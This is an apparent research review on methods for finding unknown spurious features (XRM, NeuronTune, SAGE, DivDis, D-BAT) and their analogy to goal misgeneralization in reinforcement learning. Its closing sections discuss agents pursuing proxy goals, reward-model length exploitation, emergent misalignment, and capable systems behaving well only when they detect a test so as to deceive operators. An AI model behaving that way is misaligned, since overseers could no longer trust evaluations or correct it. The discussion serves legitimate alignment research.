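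With Colored MNIST excluded, XRM recovers about 94% of the average gain from human labels. This is still a strong result, but some of the remaining datasets are weak tests of inferred environments. On ImageNetBG, group labels make no difference. On the two text datasets, almost all the benefit of human labels comes from model selection. When Pezeshki and colleagues used human validation labels to tune ERM, it scored 72.0% on MultiNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments, about the same as group DRO with human labels. The evidence that XRM's environments are useful as training groups therefore comes mainly from Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift.

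XRM's groups also worked less well with simpler learning methods. With a learner that reweighted the groups by size, the average excluding Colored MNIST was 76.4% for XRM's groups and 78.3% for human ones. With a learner that discarded data until all groups were equally large, the averages were 71.7% and 75.1%. On Waterbirds, this second learner scored 77.7% with XRM's groups and 87.1% with human ones. Group DRO may be less affected by mistakes in the inferred groups because it sets its weights by loss instead of group size.

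DomainBed is a harder test because the test environment doesn't appear in training. Pezeshki and colleagues used CORAL, which makes the distribution of features similar across environments. Over five datasets, accuracy in the worst test environment averaged 46.7% for ERM, 49.3% for CORAL with human-labeled environments and 49.4% for CORAL with environments inferred by XRM. Accuracy averaged over all test environments was 61.1%, 64.2% and 62.8% for the same three methods, so by this measure XRM's environments gave a little over half the gain that human-labeled ones did. Most of the shortfall came from DomainNet, where accuracy was 42.0% with human-labeled environments and 35.9% with XRM's. XRM divides data into only two environments, which may be too few for a dataset with more visual styles.

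### NeuronTune and the validation set

NeuronTune doesn't assign examples to groups. It looks for neurons in a trained network's last hidden layer that are more active when the network makes a mistake. For each neuron i and class y, it computes

δᵢ = median activation on misclassified examples of y − median activation on correctly classified examples of y.

For example, a neuron that detects land will be more active for the waterbirds that the network gets wrong. NeuronTune zeroes every neuron that has a positive score for any class, then retrains the last layer on class-balanced data. It repeats these steps and keeps the model with the largest sum of |δᵢ| over all neurons and classes, so model selection doesn't need group labels either.

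The table shows how worst-group accuracy depends on the data used to compute the scores. "Split validation set" means that half of the validation set was used to find the neurons and the other half to retrain the layer.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronTune, training set | 78.0 | 58.5 | 42.0 | 80.0 |
| NeuronTune, validation set | 92.2 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.4 |
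| NeuronTune, split validation set | 92.5 | 87.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 |
| Class-balanced retraining, no neurons removed | 82.7 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| DFR with validation group labels | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 |

With a split validation set, NeuronTune did slightly better than DFR on all four datasets, even though it didn't use the group labels that DFR uses. The balanced validation set may have helped on Waterbirds, since it contains many more mistakes on minority examples than a random sample would. But balance can't explain the result on CelebA, where the validation set has about the same group proportions as the training set. The benefit there seems to come from using examples that the network hasn't memorized. On CivilComments, removing neurons improved on class-balanced retraining by less than one point.

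The theory behind NeuronTune predicts a smaller improvement than the experiments show. Zheng and colleagues analyse a linear model in which retraining leaves the weight on the spurious feature unchanged and raises the weight on the invariant feature to about the same size. In minority examples, the two features then push the prediction in opposite directions and roughly cancel. A model that used to misclassify these examples would therefore classify them at about chance, but the networks in the experiments classified over 80% of them correctly on Waterbirds and CelebA.

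### SAGE and generated images

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) replaces the validation set with a balanced set of generated images. It clusters the training images of each class by their features in CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text. It then fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion with a new text token for each cluster, so that a prompt can specify, say, a landbird of the kind found in cluster 8. SAGE merges clusters whose tokens are nearly the same and generates two sets of images. The first adds images for small clusters to the training data. The second has the same number of images for each merged cluster, and SAGE uses it to retrain the last layer as DFR would.

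SAGE reached worst-group accuracies of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. Luo and colleagues list 89.9% and 88.9% for group DRO with true labels. They also claim a lead of up to 7.7 points over the best methods without group labels, but their comparison leaves out XRM, BAM and NeuronTune. XRM's published score on CelebA is 3.4 points higher than SAGE's, and NeuronTune's on Waterbirds is 2.7 points higher. SAGE's Waterbirds result is still notable because the method never uses the balanced validation set.

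Most of the gain comes from the generated images used to retrain the last layer. Adding images only to the training set raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer on generated images, without adding any to the training set, achieved up to 88.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA.

The clusters follow the spurious attributes closely in some datasets. On CelebA, 98% of people had the same gender as the majority of their cluster, compared with 58% if each class formed one cluster. On Waterbirds, 94% of images had the same background as the majority of their cluster, but one cluster per class would already give 86%.

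The number of generated images per cluster also affects the result. When Luo and colleagues tried three values, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining ranged from 84.1% to 88.6% on Waterbirds and from 62.6% to 73.4% on MetaShift. They also used different thresholds for merging clusters on different datasets. They don't explain how they chose these settings, and someone with a new dataset would have to choose them without group labels.

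### Comparing scores across papers

Baselines for the same dataset vary enough to change the ranking of methods. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.3% in Creager et al., 66.4% in Pezeshki et al., 69.1% in Yang et al., 72.6% in Zheng et al. and 73.2% in Luo et al. A method that scores 78% would improve on ERM by about 18 points in Creager et al. and by about 5 in Luo et al.

Reported scores for the oracle also vary. For group DRO with true labels on Waterbirds, Park and colleagues list 78.6%, while Li and colleagues give 91.4%. XRM's 88.1% is well above the first figure but below the second. It is therefore safest to compare a method with ERM and oracle results that the same researchers obtained using the same code.

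Average accuracy is even less comparable across papers because they may weight the groups differently. Suppose a Waterbirds model correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 75% of landbirds on water, 66% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its average accuracy is 96.8% if the groups are weighted by their shares of the training set and 85.6% if they are weighted by their shares of the test set. This difference in weighting may be why Pezeshki and colleagues list average accuracies of both 97.3% and 83.8% for ERM in the same table.

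Papers can also define the groups differently. CivilComments records mentions of eight identities, but Zheng and colleagues describe it as having four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. Merging the identities can hide a low score on one of them, so worst-group accuracy over the four groups is never lower than over the finer groups. This may explain why DFR scores 81.8% on CivilComments in their paper but 70.1% in Li and colleagues' list. Different group definitions might also explain NSF's surprising lead over group DRO on this dataset.

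MetaShift has the same problem. ERM scored 64.2% when Luo and colleagues trained on 1,024 images, and 82.1% when Yang and colleagues trained on 2,276.

Group labels may raise a method's score even if it never trains on them. Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% for ERM on CelebA when no group labels are available. Park and colleagues list 62.6% for ERM and attribute it to the same benchmark, which also includes runs with group labels. ERM doesn't train on these labels, so the five extra points probably come from using them for model selection.

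Small differences may also be due to chance. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, so each photograph counts for 0.56 points of accuracy on that group, and XRM's lead of 0.8 points over human labels amounts to between one and two photographs. At 88% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.4 points for this group and 1.3 points for the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set. Repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't remove this error because the test images stay the same.

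### Human labels as an imperfect ceiling

A method that matches group DRO may still fall short of the best possible use of group labels. On Waterbirds, DFR reached 92.9% using group labels only for the validation data, well above the 86.5% that group DRO reached and XRM matched. SCER, a method from Park and colleagues, uses group labels in training to find the direction in which a class's average features change with its background. It penalizes a classifier for relying on this direction and rewards it for relying on the direction that separates the classes. SCER reached 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, compared with 78.6% and 89.0% for group DRO in the same table.

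Correct labels can also hurt if the learning method uses them badly. MultiNLI has six groups, and the smallest has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. The learner that discards data to equalize the groups can therefore keep at most 9,126 examples, or 4.4% of the data. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments, this learner scored 52.4% with human labels, 69.7% with class labels and 72.0% with XRM's environments. XRM's environments may have done better only because they left the learner with more examples, not because they describe the data better.

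Human groups can also be too coarse. Luo and colleagues retrained a last layer on CelebA and got 62.8% with 728 photographs balanced across human-labeled groups, compared with 82.6% with 564 generated ones. They suggest that their clusters balance finer differences within each human group. However, they retrained the layer only once and left out DFR's usual regularization, which they acknowledge contributed to the low score. The full version of DFR with human labels scores higher than both.

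### Training sets without minority examples

In Waterbirds-100%, a harder version of Waterbirds, every training image shows the bird on its usual background. True group labels are useless in training here because the background label repeats the class label. Two of the four groups are empty, so group DRO can do no more than balance the classes. Error-based methods also fail, because there are no minority examples for the first model to misclassify. JTT would instead upweight ordinary images that happen to be difficult.

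The tests with grey backgrounds showed that a network trained on such data can still learn what the birds look like. But the bird and the background both predict every training label, so the labelled images give no basis for choosing the bird over the background. A validation set with minority examples can provide that basis, and DFR can then retrain the last layer on that set.

The version of MetaShift that Luo and colleagues use poses a similar problem. In training, all the cats are on beds or sofas and all the dogs are with benches or bikes. At test time, both animals appear with shelves. The table includes three methods from earlier work. MaskTune hides the image regions that a trained model relies on most, then trains the model further. DISC looks for concepts whose influence is unstable and alters the training data to weaken that influence. DaC splits images into parts and trains on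 new combinations of those parts.

| Method | Group labels in validation | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 64.2 |
| JTT | Yes | 64.6 |
| MaskTune | No | 66.3 |
| DFR | Yes | 72.8 |
| DISC | No | 73.5 |
| DaC | Yes | 78.3 |
| SAGE | No | 79.1 |

JTT gained almost nothing over ERM, as expected from the argument about errors. The validation set consists of 81 pictures of cats and dogs with shelves, so any method that used it had access to the test background. SAGE did not use these pictures, but it relied on CLIP and Stable Diffusion, which were trained on huge collections of other images. Adding generic pictures of cats and dogs from Stable Diffusion raised ERM's score only to 65.6%, while adding pictures from SAGE's fine-tuned generator raised it to 70.3%. The larger gain therefore depended on which pictures the generator produced as well as on its pretraining.

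## Is finding unknown spurious features like preventing goal misgeneralization?

Finding unknown spurious features and preventing goal misgeneralization have much the same structure when a designer can generate training situations and reward the right behaviour in them, but the similarity weakens for capable systems in open-ended settings. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal that coincided with the intended one in training. The standard examples come from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

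### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents perform on new levels. The agent starts on the far left, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only by reaching a coin on the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, each with a coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

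An agent can also hit a coin by accident on its way right, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often agents would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained agents missed it less often than that, so the coin may have influenced them a little. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and also found that spreading the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to handle coins anywhere.

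A little variety in the training data doesn't always prevent goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and varied the cheese's position within a region around the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

### The analogy, term by term

| Learning from pooled data | Goal misgeneralization | In CoinRun |
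|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | Intended goal | Get the coin |
| Spurious feature | Proxy goal | Reach the right-hand end |
| Majority groups | Levels where both goals call for the same behaviour | Coin at the right-hand end |
| Minority groups | Levels that separate the goals | Coin elsewhere |
| ERM | Maximizing average reward | Ordinary training |
| No minority examples, as in Waterbirds-100% | No training level separates the goals | Coin always at the right-hand end |

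Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse training environments might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward.

In the last row of the table, the intended goal and the proxy earn the same reward in every training level. A learning algorithm would therefore produce the same agent whichever goal the designers had in mind, as in the impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues. Even environment labels would not help, because the proxy never fails in training.

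In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek yellow objects or lines, and the training reward did not distinguish between those goals.

The problem changes when 2% of CoinRun levels have the coin somewhere other than the end. An agent that misses the coin in those levels gets no reward, so a perfect optimizer would learn to collect it. Real training is imperfect and may not teach this, because such rare levels barely affect the average reward. Waterbirds is therefore a closer match to this case than Colored MNIST, where even a perfect optimizer would rely mainly on colour.

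### Training models to disagree

If two rules fit the training data equally well, a learner can keep both and let someone with more information choose. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method of this kind, DivDis. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled data from the setting where the model will operate. A network with several output heads learns to

minimize: Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ).

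L(fᵢ) is the loss of head i on the labelled data. The second term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero if the predictions are independent. The third term keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix p(y), so that no head gives every example the same label.

DivDis trains its heads to make statistically independent predictions, not just different ones, because a head that always predicts the opposite of another still uses the same feature. In a balanced set of unlabelled Waterbirds images, bird and background are independent, so one head can use the bird and another the background. But if bird and background matched in 95% of the unlabelled images, with equally common classes, those two heads would have 0.71 bits of mutual information, and the penalty on mutual information would discourage this solution. DivDis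 therefore depends on unlabelled data in which the spurious correlation is weaker than in the labelled data.

A person then labels a few of the images the heads disagree on most, and DivDis keeps the most accurate head. With two heads and two classes, only one head can be right about each of these images. A single label was enough in one experiment.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples in training. It reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of models and 36.0% when that pair was given the same selection step. The unlabelled images came from the balanced validation set, which made the task easier. On the standard CelebA dataset, DivDis reached 55.0% and JTT 81.1% when settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. When settings were chosen by average accuracy, DivDis stayed at 55.0% and JTT fell to 40.6%.

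Lee and colleagues warn that the heads won't diverge if only one function can fit the training data well. This would probably be a problem on Colored MNIST, where minimising the training loss would push both heads towards using colour.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains its models one after another. The first learns as usual. The second minimizes its training loss plus a multiple of

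−log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

on unlabelled examples, where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0. If both models give a class 90%, this term is 1.71. If the second model gives that class 10% instead, it falls to 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where two binary features both match the label perfectly in training and the first model uses only one of them. If the unlabelled data contain the features in new combinations, the second model will use the other feature.

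The table shows test accuracy in percent on three datasets where an easy feature and the intended one coincide in training.

| Easy feature and intended feature | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape of a digit | 12.3 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Digit and item of clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |

The last column uses images of other kinds, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks. For coloured digits, it also uses an easier task, with five classes instead of ten, on which ERM scored 27.1%. Each score is for whichever of two models did better on validation data. Both models fit the training pattern, so choosing between them required labelled examples that separate the features.

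D-BAT fails if the second model can easily distinguish training data from unlabelled data. Suppose the unlabelled photographs are all darker. The second model could use the background in both sets and reverse its prediction for dark images. It would then fit the training labels and disagree with the first model on the unlabelled data without learning anything about birds.

Other work has found practical limits. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best can lower accuracy by up to 20 points on Waterbirds and Office-Home. The best choice depends on the unlabelled data, and adding more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, say that training models to disagree on supplied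 data takes a lot of computation, although a DivDis training step takes only about twice as much as an ordinary one. Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, avoid retraining by adding small adjustable layers to a trained network and searching for settings that keep its accuracy but change its predictions. They tested this on small image datasets.

### Concept extrapolation on CoinRun

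In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of several hypotheses to an agent's reward. They call this concept extrapolation, which means safely extending concepts learned in training to new environments. Their algorithm, ACE, belongs to the company Aligned AI.

An agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end of the level and getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen function.

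Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward function | 71.7% |

Maximizing the average can work because an agent may be able to reach both the coin and the end of the level. A classifier rarely has this option, since it must call a waterbird on land either a waterbird or a landbird.

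The best ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper doesn't report how well an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward would do, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem ACE solved. It also doesn't explain how the algorithm arrives at its two reward functions.

Outside checking appears to have been limited. According to a footnote, an author on the original CoinRun study found the scoring method reasonable, but that is not a replication. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported the company's figures and a pending patent, but no independent test. He describes ACE as working out which objective best fits the new data, whereas the 71.7% in the paper required a person to choose. According to a post announcing the result, *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly*, the algorithm would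 soon be available for testing.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) return to the case where a spurious feature always matches the label. They argue that the correct generalization is then fundamentally underspecified, and propose learning a set of concepts instead of one. Four of them also worked on the CoinRun paper, so this isn't an independent check either.

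### Searching for levels that separate the goals

If a designer can reward the right behaviour whenever the goals diverge, the difficulty is finding enough levels where they do. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, search for these levels using regret. The regret of a policy π, the rule by which an agent acts, in a level θ is

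G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Regret is therefore how much reward the agent gives up compared with the best possible policy.

Suppose that total reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior in a share α of training levels. A policy that always follows the proxy then loses at most α on average in training. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best average reward can end with this policy. Let β be the share of deployment levels in which following the proxy can lose more than C. The policy can then lose more than βC on average after deployment. If α is 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training but can lose more than 0.5 after deployment.

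Minimax regret training instead aims to

minimize over π: max over θ of G(π; θ).

In the basic theorem, the policy can observe which level it is in, so an ideal policy has zero regret in every level. A trained policy within ε of this ideal has at most ε regret in each level, however rare, and so has at most ε expected regret under any mixture of levels.

Minimax regret resembles group DRO, but it needs no groups and uses regret instead of loss. In a maze where the cheese is unreachable, every policy scores zero, so a method that selected mazes only for low reward would concentrate on that one. Minimax regret ignores the maze because every policy's regret there is also zero. Classification has no equally simple way to separate minority examples from mislabelled ones, because the lowest achievable loss on a noisy example is usually unknown.

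Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in small grid mazes. Ordinary training on random levels failed when the proxy was the corner where the cheese usually lay, until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. It needed only 1% when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The regret-based methods train the agent on a store of levels where its estimated regret is high. All of them worked in the corner maze when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The most advanced version also edited levels and had access to the maximum possible reward for each. It worked in every environment tested, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the proxy.

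Without that knowledge, the methods estimate the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent has achieved there. This went wrong in a game where agents earn rewards by opening chests with keys. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting keys was a good proxy. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. High rewards were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the agent's regret there looked smaller than it was. The editing method then did worse than training on random levels.

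Regret can't guide training towards levels that the search never produces. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prevented goal misgeneralization even when none of the original training levels separated the goals, but only when edits could create levels that separated them. They also assume that the reward is correct in those levels, and compare this to the assumption in work on spurious correlations that labels are reliable.

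### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike a classifier's labels, an agent's actions affect what it sees next. An agent that always runs right may never see what happens when it turns back for a coin. Langosco and colleagues note that each update to the policy shifts the training distribution. The invariance condition compares environments with fixed distributions, so it doesn't transfer directly to agents. Designers can partly address this because they still control the levels, and minimax regret uses the dependence on the policy to choose levels that suit the current one. But this approach has limits, because in the game with keys and chests, the agent couldn't tell from its own experience what it was missing.

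A goal also involves more than a single feature. The CoinRun agent had a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on those values. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so the actor had learned a different proxy from the critic. This matters less if the proxy is defined by behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define it this way by comparing the policies that are best for each goal, so their method doesn't need to identify a feature inside the network. Methods that infer two environments from one dominant shortcut have more trouble with an agent that has learned several shortcuts.

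Measuring success is harder too. Waterbirds has four groups to check, but nobody can list every situation in which an agent's proxy might diverge from its intended goal. Researchers can use regret to score an agent without such a list. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one maze layout with the cheese in 122 different positions, but they could do this because they already knew that the cheese's position mattered. The objection therefore seems right for any setting that a level generator doesn't cover.

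The most serious difference is that a capable system might behave well only when it detects a test. Langosco and colleagues warn that systems with the wrong goal may deceive their operators. Such a system would show little regret in any test it recognized. "This is a test" could be treated as another spurious feature, since it would predict good behaviour in training but not afterwards. The usual remedy of adding examples that break the correlation would then require tests that the system can't distinguish from real use. D-BAT has a simpler version of this problem when its second model can tell the two datasets apart.

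Two replies are more optimistic, and both are about capability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable systems will also be better at finding the rare situations where an agent fails. In a comment on *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly*, a reader says that any agent able to do science would recognize the coin and the right-hand end as competing hypotheses, and would run an experiment or ask a person. But goal misgeneralization is by definition a failure that capability doesn't prevent. An agent can recognize that its designers meant the coin and still pursue the right-hand end.

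### Reward models and language models

A reward model learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers, and the language model is then trained to raise those scores. If the reward model relies on a spurious feature such as length, the language model can score higher just by writing longer answers. This also changes the distribution of answers that the reward model scores.

Finding such features from the reward model's errors would have the same problem with noisy labels as JTT. Suppose the longer of two answers is truly better in 90% of pairs, and raters choose the worse answer 20% of the time. If a reward model always prefers the longer answer, about 69% of its apparent errors would be rating mistakes.

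DivDis suggests instead training two reward models that agree on the existing comparisons, then asking raters about new pairs on which the models disagree. Several careful ratings of each pair would reduce the noise. But if both models rely on length, they may never disagree about the pairs that would expose this reliance.

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) studied a related problem in language models, using known examples of good behaviour instead of inferred groups. It compared seven methods for preventing misgeneralization with limited alignment data. One kind of misgeneralization it tested was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. It found a consistent trade-off between improving the model's capabilities and keeping it aligned.
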